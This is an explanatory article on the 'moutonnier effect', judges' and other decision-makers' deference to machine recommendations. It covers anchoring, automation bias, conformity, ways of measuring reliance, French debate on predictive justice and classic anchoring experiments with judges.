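# The moutonnier effect and anchoring in human deference to machine recommendations

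## Terms and measures used in the evidence

The moutonnier effect is the tendency of decision-makers to follow machine recommendations, meaning scores, predictions or proposed decisions that software gives to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. The name comes from the French "effet moutonnier", after the sheep (*mouton*) that follows its flock. The jurist Antoine Garapon and the philosopher Jean Lassègue applied the phrase to judges and predictive software. Psychologists had already studied much the same behaviour for decades under other names, chiefly anchoring and automation bias. The effect matters to law because many rules on automated systems require human oversight, meaning that a person must monitor a system's outputs and be able to reject them. This requirement protects people only if the overseer does reject bad outputs.

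Suppose a judge must decide whether to hold a defendant in custody until trial. She has a file with the charge, past convictions and a letter from an employer. She also has a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend, miss court or be harmed. Using the file alone, she would estimate a 40% chance of a new arrest, but the software's estimate is 60%. She settles on 50% and orders detention. Did she give the score too much weight?

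The software plainly swayed her, but we cannot tell whether it swayed her too much from the ten points she moved without a standard to judge them by. If the software predicts arrests far better than she does, she may have moved too little. If a clerk typed 60 where the program had produced 16, she moved in the wrong direction. The cause also matters, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

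### Four reasons for following a machine

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number (the anchor) on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) summarises their account, in which people start from an initial value, adjust it using what they know, and stop adjusting too soon. The initial value can also come from the person's own unfinished calculation. For example, an anchored judge would start at 60, find reasons in the file to go lower, and stop at 50 when the file warranted 40.

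An experimenter can test for anchoring by replacing the software's score with a number that the judge knows is meaningless, such as one drawn from a hat. If her estimate still moves towards that number, the cause cannot be the software's accuracy, its authority, or fear of being blamed for ignoring the number. The test establishes that people anchor on numbers, but it does not measure how much of the movement towards a real score is due to anchoring, since a real score also carries information.

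Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated aid. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka separated two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a judge overlooks a threat to a witness on page 30 of the file because the software raised no warning. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, the judge acts on a high score that is based on another man's convictions, although the file would have shown her the mix-up.

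Omission errors help separate automation bias from anchoring, because when an aid gives no warning, there is no number to anchor on. Skitka tested for these errors in a simulated flying task. One group had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the other had only the gauges and the map. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and Skitka compared how often each group missed those six. Commission errors don't allow this comparison, because the group without the aid had no recommendations to follow. To study them, Skitka asked whether people fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it, and she wrote scenarios that made the automated and ordinary information equally visible. In a courtroom study, the equivalent measure would be a record of which pages the judge opened before deciding.

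Conformity is adopting the choice of others, either because one takes it as information or to avoid the consequences of standing apart. Software built from past judgments can stand in for colleagues because its output is close to what other judges usually decide. A judge who knows that the whole courthouse follows the software's score can also conform by following it. An experimenter could keep the score at 60 and vary only what judges hear about their peers, telling some that most colleagues followed the score in similar cases and others that most departed from it. Anchoring predicts the same movement toward the score in both groups. If the first group follows the score more, conformity accounts for the difference.

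Fear of blame overlaps with conforming to avoid the penalties of dissent, but here the judge fears being held responsible afterwards, and she may fear this even if she has no idea what her colleagues do. If she releases a man with a high score and he attacks someone, the score can be used as evidence against her, whereas a man she detains despite a low score has no chance to prove her wrong. Fear of blame should therefore have the most effect when the score is high and the judge inclines to release, while an anchor should pull estimates both up and down. Another sign of fear of blame would be a gap between her private estimate and her decision, for example if she still puts the risk at 40 when asked in private but orders the detention that the score favours. Skitka used a simpler method, a questionnaire item on whether the aid had let participants "off-load responsibility", though people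 may not know this about themselves or want to admit it.

In real decisions the causes of deference mix, and the terms for them overlap too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, treats anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias. A paper with "automation bias" in its title may therefore have measured anchoring on a number, so an experiment's design is a better guide to the cause than its label.

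People can also rely too little on machine recommendations. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists people's belief in their own ability among the reasons they don't use a system's advice. A judge who rejects every score after one notorious mistake avoids the moutonnier effect, but may still make worse decisions than a judge who follows the scores.

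### The anchoring index and the weight of advice

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, devised the usual yardstick for anchoring. A calibration group first estimates some uncertain quantities without any anchor. The experimenters take a low anchor and a high anchor from the spread of those answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, so that the anchors fit the range of guesses people make unaided. New participants then say whether the true value lies above or below one of the anchors, and give their own estimate. In a question of this type that *What have I just done?* describes, some people consider whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles and others whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000. The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates of the two groups, divided by the difference between the two anchors:

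anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 100 and 700, and the two groups' median estimates are 200 and 500. The medians differ by 300 and the anchors by 600, so the index is 0.5. An index of 0 would mean the anchor made no difference to the median, and an index of 1 would mean the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

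The index describes groups, and participants don't have to give an estimate before seeing the anchor. A judge is in a similar position when the score is clipped to the front of the file. However, the index is calculated the same way whether or not the anchor is informative. In *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment, the numbers shown to participants usually gave the past size of the quantity they had to estimate. An index computed from such numbers combines anchoring with the sensible use of relevant information.

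For advice that people have some reason to heed, researchers more often use the weight of advice. It comes from experiments on what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework, where "judge" means anyone who receives advice and must decide what to do with it. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

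weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The judge with the file began at 40, saw a score of 60 and ended at 50. She moved 10 points out of a possible 20, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the machine's may come from a person who moved a long way toward it or from one who was close all along. An observer needs the person's first estimate to tell which happened.

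The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, a judge who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3. The weight is negative when a judge moves away from the advice, so a judge who sees advice of 60 and moves from 40 to 30 has a weight of −0.5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can mask the true extent of anchoring. They also describe an alternative, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of movement. With advice of 60, a judge who moves from 40 to 30 gets 0.25 (10 ÷ 40), and so does a judge who moves from 40 to 45 (5 ÷ 20).

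Averages also require careful interpretation. If half of a group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it outright, the mean weight is 0.5, although no one split the difference as the judge did.

Tversky and Kahneman allowed that a person's own earlier figure can serve as an anchor, so a judge who has just written down 40 may stay close to it. A weight measured after the judge has written down an estimate could therefore understate the influence of a score on a judge who sees it before forming any view.

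A weight can also be read as a measure of trust. In the model from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a person with a weight of 0.5 treats the advice as being as precise as her own estimate, and a person with a weight of 0.75 treats it as three times as precise. Whether a given weight is justified depends on the actual accuracy of the advice and of the person's own estimate, so no single weight marks the point where good use of advice turns into deference.

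### Why wrong recommendations matter most

Many recommendations, such as "detain" or "release", are proposals that a person either follows or overrides. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Since the recommendation may be right or wrong, there are four outcomes.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
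| **Machine wrong** | Over-reliance | Corrective override |

Only the bottom row can reveal over-reliance. When the machine is right, a judge who studied the file for an hour and one who signed without opening it reach the same correct decision. Their decisions can differ when the machine is wrong and the file contains enough information to reveal the error.

For the same reason, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of the moutonnier effect. Suppose a machine recommends one of two options in each of 100 decisions and is right in 90. One judge follows the 90 correct recommendations and overrides the 10 wrong ones. Another follows all 10 wrong recommendations and overrides 10 of the correct ones. Both agree with the machine 90 times, but the first gets all 100 decisions right and the second gets 80. To distinguish such cases, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores trials with correct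 advice separately from trials with incorrect advice. It calls rejecting incorrect advice "corrective overriding".

A stricter scheme also records what the person decided before seeing the advice. If a judge had already chosen detention and the machine then recommends it, her agreement does not show that she relied on it, even if both are wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a version by Max Schemmer and colleagues that counts only cases where the person and the machine initially disagree and one of them is right. This version defines over-reliance narrowly, as a person switching from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation. The method gives a more accurate count of the cases where advice did harm, but it leaves out the doctor or judge who never formed a view because the machine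 had supplied one.

Switching from a right answer to a wrong one on a machine's recommendation is not necessarily foolish. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a machine that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to that machine has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever of the two could be expected to do better, not by how the single case turned out. On this view, over-reliance can be observed when a recommendation is wrong, but following a wrong recommendation does not prove over-reliance.

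Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base a definition on the same idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They take the cases in which person and machine disagree and count how often the person goes with the machine. Over-reliance means doing so more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They treat failure to tell good recommendations from bad as a separate problem. Suppose a judge and a machine disagree in ten cases, each with two options, the machine is right in seven, and the case files contain enough information to show which seven. A judge who follows seven recommendations has the ideal rate of reliance. But if three of those seven are wrong, she decides only four of the ten cases correctly, whereas following the machine every time would have given her seven. Telling her to trust the machine less would not help, because she would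 still be unable to spot its mistakes.

It is hard to define a mistake in a risk score. If a score of 60 in 100 is accurate, 40 of every 100 defendants who receive it will stay out of trouble, so one defendant doing so doesn't prove the score wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an error they can identify, such as a wrong reading of a scan, or by giving the same file to many people and varying the score at random, so that any systematic difference between the groups' decisions must come from the score.

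## What Garapon and Lassègue say about judges and predictive software

In 2018 Garapon and Lassègue, a philosopher who specialises in Alan Turing's work, published *Justice digitale*, a book about what computing does to law and to the idea of justice. Fronza and Caruso (2018) interviewed Garapon about the book in *Ti faresti giudicare da un algoritmo?*, for the Italian legal journal *Questione Giustizia*, and asked him to explain the "effet moutonnier". He said that he and Lassègue had wanted to study digital technology through the philosophy of knowledge, especially the work of Ernst Cassirer, rather than measure how well it performs.

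Della Morte (2018) reviews the book's wider argument in *L'algoritmo in tribunale*. Garapon and Lassègue treat digital code as a new kind of writing that no human reads directly, because a string of zeros and ones means nothing until a program processes it. A program that processes thousands of rulings finds correlations between the features of cases and their outcomes. In the digital model of justice they describe, these correlations, rather than legal reasoning, determine the law. They object that deriving a rule from a prediction assumes that the future will repeat the past, and they propose abandoning the "myth of delegation to machines" and judging digital justice by political values such as liberty and dignity.

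Garapon told Fronza and Caruso that these correlations can become binding in practice even if they do not correspond to the application of the law. Unlike a statute, a correlation imposes no duty on judges, but the moutonnier effect offers an explanation of why they may follow it anyway.

### Software that predicts what judges will do

Predictive software, called *justice prédictive* in French, uses past rulings to estimate how courts would decide a similar dispute. The Loi pour une République numérique of October 2016 opened court decisions to the public as data, which gave developers the rulings they needed. Bordere, in *Les algorithmes rêvent-ils d'un droit factualisé ?*, describes how such a tool would handle a road accident. The tool would use legal criteria only to narrow the set of rulings. It would then look for the cases with the most similar facts, such as the victim's age, sex,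 job and incapacity for work, and compute statistics on their outcomes.

French-style predictive software forecasts what judges will do, whereas a risk score forecasts what a defendant will do. The software's users are themselves judges, so its forecasts can change the decisions they predict and help make themselves true. French lawyers call this the performative effect. It is also harder to say when such a forecast is wrong. If 70% of courts refuse a certain claim, that figure may be accurate even though the refusals are legally wrong.

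Some of the early excitement came from using the word "predict" loosely. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, recall a much-cited experiment on more than 500 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. A model inferred the outcome from the reasons the court had written, and was correct in almost 80% of cases. Since those reasons exist only in a finished judgment, the experiment did not show that software could forecast a pending case.

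### A judge and 100 colleagues

Fronza and Caruso suggested to Garapon that statistics would amount to an X-ray of judges' output and put them under pressure. He agreed, and gave the example of a French start-up that offers to tell a judge how 100 of her colleagues would decide her case. If she learns that 70% of them would decide it one way, he said, she may follow the majority like a sheep and may also stop taking responsibility for the result. But he thought the software could also have the opposite effect and bring out a little-known virtue of judges, the courage to decide against most of their colleagues.

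Conformity fits this example best among the causes of deference described earlier, and relief from blame fits almost as well. Anchoring fits less well, because the judge could follow colleagues after hearing only that "most" of them would refuse the claim, with no number to anchor on.

Unlike an arbitrary anchor, the 70% could also be informative. If 100 judges had each read the file independently, and each was more likely to be right than wrong, a 70 to 30 majority would be strong evidence that a judge should take seriously. But a start-up can't get 100 judges to read every file, so it has to infer the 70% from rulings in other cases that share some recorded features with this one. If the database does not record the decisive fact, those cases may differ from this one on that fact.

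Garapon cited no psychological research in his answer. Other legal writers have drawn on psychology, but on different parts of it. Simoncini (2019), in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, used nudge theory, which studies how the presentation of options steers choices, and focused on the advantage an option gains from being the default. Brigaglia, in *Bias, giustizia predittiva e autorevolezza della giurisdizione*, linked predictive justice to implicit bias in judging, with French open data and the website Supralegem as his example. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, does mention anchoring, but it uses the term for people's difficulty in changing an opinion they have formed of an AI system, not for the influence of the system's numbers.

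Palmirani (2026), in *L'IA nella giustizia*, worries about chatbots that persuade judges or flatter their first hypotheses. She cites Kahneman only to make the point that humans also err, and she does not discuss the moutonnier effect. Garapon's judge knows what the majority thinks and gives in to it, whereas Palmirani's judge has adopted a machine's conclusion and believes that she reached it alone. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking judges afterwards what had influenced them, because only Garapon's judge would be able to say. The idea that the moutonnier effect is a form of anchoring is therefore a hypothesis to test, not part of Garapon's explanation.

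### From one judge to the case law

Garapon's example concerns one judge who, in one case, sees how the majority ruled and follows it. The argument that correlations come to determine the law needs further steps. Departing from the majority must have drawbacks for the judge, rulings must converge, and the converged rulings must feed the next version of the software. Garapon touched on some of these steps, and other people supplied the rest.

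An experimenter could test whether judges follow the majority by giving many of them the same file and telling each, at random, that 30, 50 or 70 of 100 colleagues would refuse the claim. If Garapon is right, refusals should rise with the number. This would not separate conformity from anchoring, because the same figure is both the machine's output and the information about colleagues. A claim for money allows a cleaner test. One group learns that colleagues award €10,000 on average in such cases, and another learns that the claim's registration number is 10,000. Any pull toward 10,000 in the second group would be anchoring, which experimenters have also looked for in sentencing judges. Any extra pull in the first group would come from knowing what colleagues award.

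Garapon hinted at how hard it is for a judge to depart from the software's recommendation when he spoke of pressure and courage. In Simoncini's more explicit account, an automated system that enters a human decision process tends over time to "capture" the decision because it is convenient, whatever its accuracy. Following the system spares a judge the work of examining the case and giving reasons, and makes her decision seem scientific and neutral. If she departs from it, she takes on extra work and risk.

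If this account is right, we would expect judges to follow the software more often in its third year than in its first month, even in the same kind of case. We would also expect them to follow it less often if a court required equally full reasons whether they followed it or departed from it. If they followed it just as often, the effort of giving reasons was probably not what kept them with the majority.

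Fronza and Caruso raised the idea that rulings would converge when they asked whether big data would make decisions uniform and judges replaceable. Garapon answered only the question about replacement, saying he did not expect it. But he worried about something close to convergence. Judges reinterpret a rule when they apply it, sometimes imperceptibly, and he feared that technology would make this work sterile. He said every judge remembers a case in which her own commitment helped change the case law.

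If the moutonnier effect occurs, awards in similar cases should be closer together in courts that have the software than in courts that lack it. This alone would not prove the effect, because the software might simply be making the law more coherent and predictable, a benefit that Licoppe and Dumoulin note supporters of these tools regularly promise. Unusual cases, where the file contains an important fact that the software does not record, should help distinguish the two explanations. Awards in these cases should also move towards the average if judges are following one another, but should still stand apart if the software merely helps judges treat like cases alike.

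Rulings could also converge even if judges weren't conforming. Palmirani points out that systems which group similar judgments can isolate innovative ones and may omit rare or very recent information. Even a courageous judge would be unlikely to rely on a dissenting ruling that the search never displayed. To detect this, researchers would need a record of which rulings the system showed the judge. Palmirani also quotes October 2025 guidance from Italy's judicial council, the CSM, which treats tools that suggest the prevailing interpretation as potentially affecting the judge's own evaluation.

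Garapon's explanation of the moutonnier effect did not include feedback into the data, although he said elsewhere in the interview that most algorithms predict the future as a continuation of the past. In *Algoritmi e giurisdizione*, Cavallini (2026) describes a related process, which he calls algorithmic self-reinforcement, in which the more often judges and lawyers cite a decision, the more citations it attracts, whatever the quality of its arguments. He regards this as a technical bias that developers can correct.

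Feedback is weaker than it sounds, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that judges left to themselves refuse a type of claim 70% of the time, and that one judge in five now follows the majority while the other four decide as before. Refusals rise to 76%, which is the 20% who follow plus 70% of the remaining 80%. The next version of the software displays 76%, but the same one judge in five follows it, so refusals stay at 76%. They keep rising only if more judges follow the majority as it grows, or if the independent judges start to change their views.

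Feedback could matter more when judges' opinions are changing. Suppose that awards for some injury have averaged €10,000 and that every judge comes to believe €12,000 is right. If each judge chooses the midpoint between €12,000 and the average the software displays, they award €11,000. When the displayed average rises to €11,000, they award €11,500, and after the next update they award €11,750. The software slows the change but doesn't stop it, and the delay would be longer if the displayed average included many years of old rulings. If this feedback occurs, awards should respond more slowly to new circumstances in courts that use the software.

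This performative effect also inflates the software's measured accuracy. A program that always forecast refusal would have been right 70% of the time before judges began to read its forecasts and 76% afterwards, with no improvement in the program. To measure the effect, a researcher could compare the accuracy of the same version in courts that see its forecasts and courts that do not.

### The 2017 trial in two French courts of appeal

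French judges first tried such software in 2017, in a trial that shows how working judges received it but did not test these predictions. Licoppe and Dumoulin studied the trial, which lasted about three months, involved judges from two courts of appeal and covered only civil cases. The developer, which they call PréviCompute, had won a prize at a hackathon in December 2016 for an application that calculated payments in divorce and dismissal cases. It used the prize money to develop the tool that the judges tried, with the justice ministry's support.

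The two researchers worked in one of the courts. They interviewed the firm's project leader at the beginning and end of their inquiry, and four of the judges at or after the end of the trial. Those four were half of the participants, all of whom were volunteers, and probably the more committed half.

The launch meeting went badly from the project leader's point of view. One judge greeted him by saying that the nightmare had arrived. Licoppe and Dumoulin attribute the judges' mixed feelings partly to a fear that computers would virtually impose decisions on them, but three of the four judges they interviewed spoke of curiosity or a personal interest in the technology. There were also technical problems, as the courts' software was so old that many judges saw only a degraded version of the interface, and visitors from other courts could not connect to the wifi.

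The project leader was most surprised that the judges did not discuss their cases with one another. At private companies, he was used to testers comparing notes and enjoying the break from routine. Here each judge used the software alone. Some ran trial searches, and one looked up points for files she was working on. The researchers attribute the lack of discussion to habit, since these judges normally research and prepare their files alone. This habit is relevant to Garapon's example because judges who seldom discuss their files have little occasion to conform to colleagues face to face, so a figure on the screen could show them the majority's view for the first time. The figure could equally have no effect on them, if they are used to reaching a view without asking anyone.

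The study's main finding is that templates, reference scales and standard classifications already shaped judges' decisions before the software arrived, and carried earlier rulings into new ones. Licoppe and Dumoulin conclude that the software added to an old tension between judges' independence and the control of their work, rather than raising a radically new question. A judge without predictive software may still have a scale that reflects what her colleagues usually award. If a researcher tried to measure the moutonnier effect by comparing her rulings under the software with an ideal of wholly unaided judgment, some of the convergence would be due to the scale.

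The judges' descriptions of their cases suggest that the software might add most where assessments vary. They called consumer credit and housing lease cases simple and repetitive. Compensation for dismissal was technical, but the law framed it well enough for people to formalise it. Assessments of the harm caused by a relative's death could differ widely. If existing rules and scales already make awards more alike, software should change little in dismissal cases and more in bereavement cases. The researchers think it illusory to assess how statistical tools affect judges without considering the type of case and court.

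The press reported the trial as a failure, but that is little evidence about the moutonnier effect. The interviews can't settle the question either, because they cover how judges received the software, not whether their awards changed. Three months would also be a short time to observe the gradual capture that Simoncini describes. Garapon was cautious for his own reason. He told Fronza and Caruso that the sociologist Angèle Christin had found that American judges made very little use of risk software, even though it was supposed to be mandatory.

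### A count of 431 French texts

French lawyers wrote a lot about these tools while there was still little evidence from the courts. Bordere collected 431 texts on predictive justice and on databases that aim to contain every ruling, from the start of the discussion in 2017 to 1 June 2022. Academics wrote 57% of the texts, practitioners 39%, and people from legal technology companies 4%. She recorded which arguments each text used.

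The performative effect appears in 71% of the academic texts and 59% of the practitioners' texts, or roughly 270 texts in all. As she describes it, the tools would influence the judges who use them and so call their impartiality into question. An argument in the tools' favor, that they add to knowledge of the law, appears in 69% of the academic texts and 65% of the practitioners' texts. Since 71% and 69% add up to 140%, at least 40% of the academic texts must contain both arguments.

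These figures measure how popular the argument is, not how many of the writers had checked it. The texts are also not independent of one another. Bordere found them strikingly alike in form and content, and most were short pieces, such as journal articles, book chapters and blog posts. She names Garapon as the instigator of the whole discussion, through his 2017 article "Les enjeux de la justice prédictive". The 270 texts are therefore weaker evidence than 270 independent ones would be, just as agreement among 100 judges is weaker evidence if they have all read one another's rulings.

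The French-language discussion has continued since the count ended. *La transformation digitale de la justice*, Lemaire's doctoral thesis at the Belgian universities of Namur and Liège, is about the judge's office and "predictive" justice.

Bordere criticises this literature and accuses academic lawyers of defending themselves against a threat that nobody has yet demonstrated. She objects to the argument that predictive tools "factualise" the law by putting legal rules and the facts of cases on the same level. This argument appears in 42% of the academic texts but only 15% of the practitioners' texts. She thinks the academics who use it are mainly protecting their own way of understanding law, which rests on selected rulings of the highest courts and on deduction from rules. She points out that lower courts have always produced rulings full of facts, so it is unclear why publishing them should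 change the nature of law.

The performative effect is a separate, more testable argument because it concerns what judges do rather than how scholars think about law. But the complaint about missing evidence applies to it too. Licoppe and Dumoulin observed in 2019 that French writing on predictive justice relied less on current practice in French courts than on foreign examples of a possible future. Bordere asks how anyone could measure a change in judges' reasoning without first knowing which judges will use the tools and how they already reason. Testing the performative effect would therefore require recording how much judges' rulings differ from one another before they start using the software.

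## Anchoring experiments, from a wheel of fortune to sentencing judges

Garapon's figure of 70 colleagues out of 100 might sway a judge simply because it is a number. Since 1974, psychologists have studied this possibility by giving people numbers that carry no information, first from a wheel of fortune and later from dice and a street address. Several of the later experiments recruited judges, prosecutors or junior lawyers, so they are the most relevant evidence on courts among studies that don't involve a machine.

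### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than this number, then made their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Dividing the 20-point gap between the medians by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of about 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

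The experimenters had secretly rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, according to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. This gave them two groups to compare, while participants still had every reason to think the number was arbitrary. A bigger weakness is that the instructions told people to start from the number on the wheel, so the experiment can't show that they would have done so unprompted. Later experimenters generally still asked for a comparison and then an estimate, but didn't tell people how to get from one to the other.

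The 1974 article also gives no estimates from people who saw no number, so we can't tell whether 10 pulled estimates down, 65 pulled them up, or both. Jacowitz and Kahneman solved this problem in 1995 by adding a calibration group, which answered without seeing an anchor. They converted each anchored estimate into its percentile among the calibration group's answers, which lets researchers combine questions with different units, such as miles and percentage points. For example, if someone with a high anchor guesses that a river is 1,500 miles long, and 80% of the calibration group guessed less, the estimate is at the 80th percentile.

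### Which kinds of anchoring replicate

Standard anchoring is easy to reproduce. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on demonstrating it in a classroom, recommends four pairs of questions and says that 20 participants are enough. The Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, tried to replicate 13 psychological findings in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Its anchoring questions came from Jacowitz and Kahneman's work and included one about the height of Mount Everest. Anchoring replicated consistently and with larger effects than in the original study, while many other well-known findings in psychology have replicated much less well.

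Schley and Weingarten reviewed a much larger literature in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies. They collected 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations. If the estimates in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a larger estimate than one from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

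However, the results varied enormously. Schley and Weingarten calculate that about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. An average of 0.825 is therefore a poor guide to any particular situation, and the type of anchor makes a big difference. They found weaker effects, or none, in three situations that matter here:

- The number is merely present, and nobody asks the person to compare it with anything.
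- The number belongs to a different dimension, such as a height when the question is about width.
- The number is random.

The wheel of fortune is the last of these, so the most famous demonstration of anchoring used a weaker than average type of anchor. The evidence is weaker still for subliminal anchors, which people cannot consciously see. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) note in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that an earlier finding of subliminal anchoring under time pressure failed to replicate.

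Unlike these weak anchors, a risk score concerns the same quantity the judge is estimating, isn't random, and is something she is supposed to consider. We should therefore expect it to move her estimate more than a number from a wheel would. But it also gives her better reasons to change her estimate, so a larger effect would not mean more anchoring.

The evidence is mixed on whether paying people to be accurate reduces anchoring. The meta-analysis found smaller effects when people had incentives. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, also reports a new preregistered study with 1,968 participants. Incentives made no difference in that study, as in 1974, but people's knowledge of the subject affected how much they anchored.

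In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues concluded from more than 50,000 anchored estimates that existing measures of individual susceptibility are not reliable. An experiment can show that a group anchored without showing which members are prone to it. Courts therefore lack a reliable test for identifying which judges to keep away from risk scores because they are susceptible to anchoring.

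### Why an arbitrary number moves an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people move away from the anchor but stop too soon. They supported this with an experiment in which nobody gave the participants an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. A student who multiplies the first three numbers gets 336 in the descending version but only 6 in the ascending one, and has to guess the rest from there. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

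Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process in more detail. People check whether the current value is plausible, move away from it if it isn't, and stop at the first value that is. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start at 0°C, realise that this is too warm, and go down until she reaches a temperature that could be right. Since a range of temperatures could be right, she stops at the end of the range nearest to zero. This explanation works less well for anchors that are plausible from the start. As Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in the courtroom, people have no reason to adjust away from an anchor they already find acceptable.

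If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with a total of 898 participants. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below an anchor, which was either half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer with high anchors than with low ones, but people with a two-minute limit did not anchor significantly more than people with unlimited time.

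This test was imperfect because the people with a time limit hardly reported feeling more hurried than the others, even though they finished in less than half the time. But the other three studies found no effect of time either. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the insufficient adjustment model, although they still think some other model of adjustment is the most promising way to explain anchoring.

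Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different explanation, called selective accessibility. When a person compares a quantity with an anchor, she considers whether the two could be equal and searches her memory for reasons why they might be. Those reasons then come to mind first when she makes her own estimate. For example, a judge who has just considered whether five years is the right sentence for a rape will readily recall that the defendant used force, but will be slower to recall facts in his favour.

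Reaction times seemed to support this explanation. Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 Deutschmarks. These people then recognised the names of expensive makes, such as Mercedes, more easily than people asked about 20,000 Deutschmarks. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack adapted the test for lawyers, who threw dice to set a prosecutor's demand and then sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory. The lawyers sorted the incriminating words much faster after a high throw than after a low one.

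But Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had repeatedly failed to replicate one of the key results behind selective accessibility, and Röseler and colleagues consider the model falsified. The experiment with lawyers has the same kind of design as the earlier reaction-time studies, so it would need a successful replication before anyone could conclude that a high number makes judges think of incriminating facts.

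Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor may distort how people use the response scale without changing what they believe. The researchers who ran the main American experiments on judges describe a similar idea on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. An adult looks small next to an elephant and large next to a cat. Similarly, someone who has just considered whether the average textbook costs more than $7,000 will feel that $150 is too low and give a higher figure, even though she has learned nothing about textbooks.

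Frederick and Mochon found that a number changed people's answers on the scale it came from but not their related judgments on similar scales. If the number had changed what people believed about the object, those related judgments should have changed too. Other results are harder to explain as an effect on the scale alone. Strack and Mussweiler found that an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its width less than estimates of its height, although both are lengths. Englich cites experiments on personal injury claims in which a larger request for compensation raised both the award and the judged probability that the defendant had caused the injuries. Money and probability are on different scales, so the request must have affected beliefs as well, perhaps because people thought that a plaintiff who asks for more has a stronger case.

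None of the three explanations accounts for all the results, and more than one may be correct. For a judge who sets a prison term, it matters little whether an anchor distorts her beliefs or only her use of the scale, because the number she writes down is the sentence. The distinction matters more for a judge who must either detain or release a defendant. If a high risk score only distorts her use of the scale, she may write down a 50% risk instead of 40% and be no more willing to detain him.

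### Judges who awarded damages

The best-known American experiment on judges is reported in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich. According to their description, quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, they tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five cognitive illusions. In the anchoring test, the judges decided how much to award a plaintiff. Some first had to rule on what the researchers call a frivolous motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear certain disputes.

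Judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000 on average, while those who had ruled on it awarded $882,000, or 29% less. We can't compute an anchoring index from these figures because no group was given a high anchor. The $75,000 minimum applies whatever the plaintiff's injuries are, so it gave no information about what they were worth. The test is less clean than the wheel of fortune, though, because the motion came from the defendant, and a judge might have taken it as a weak sign that the defendant had some reason to think the claim was small.

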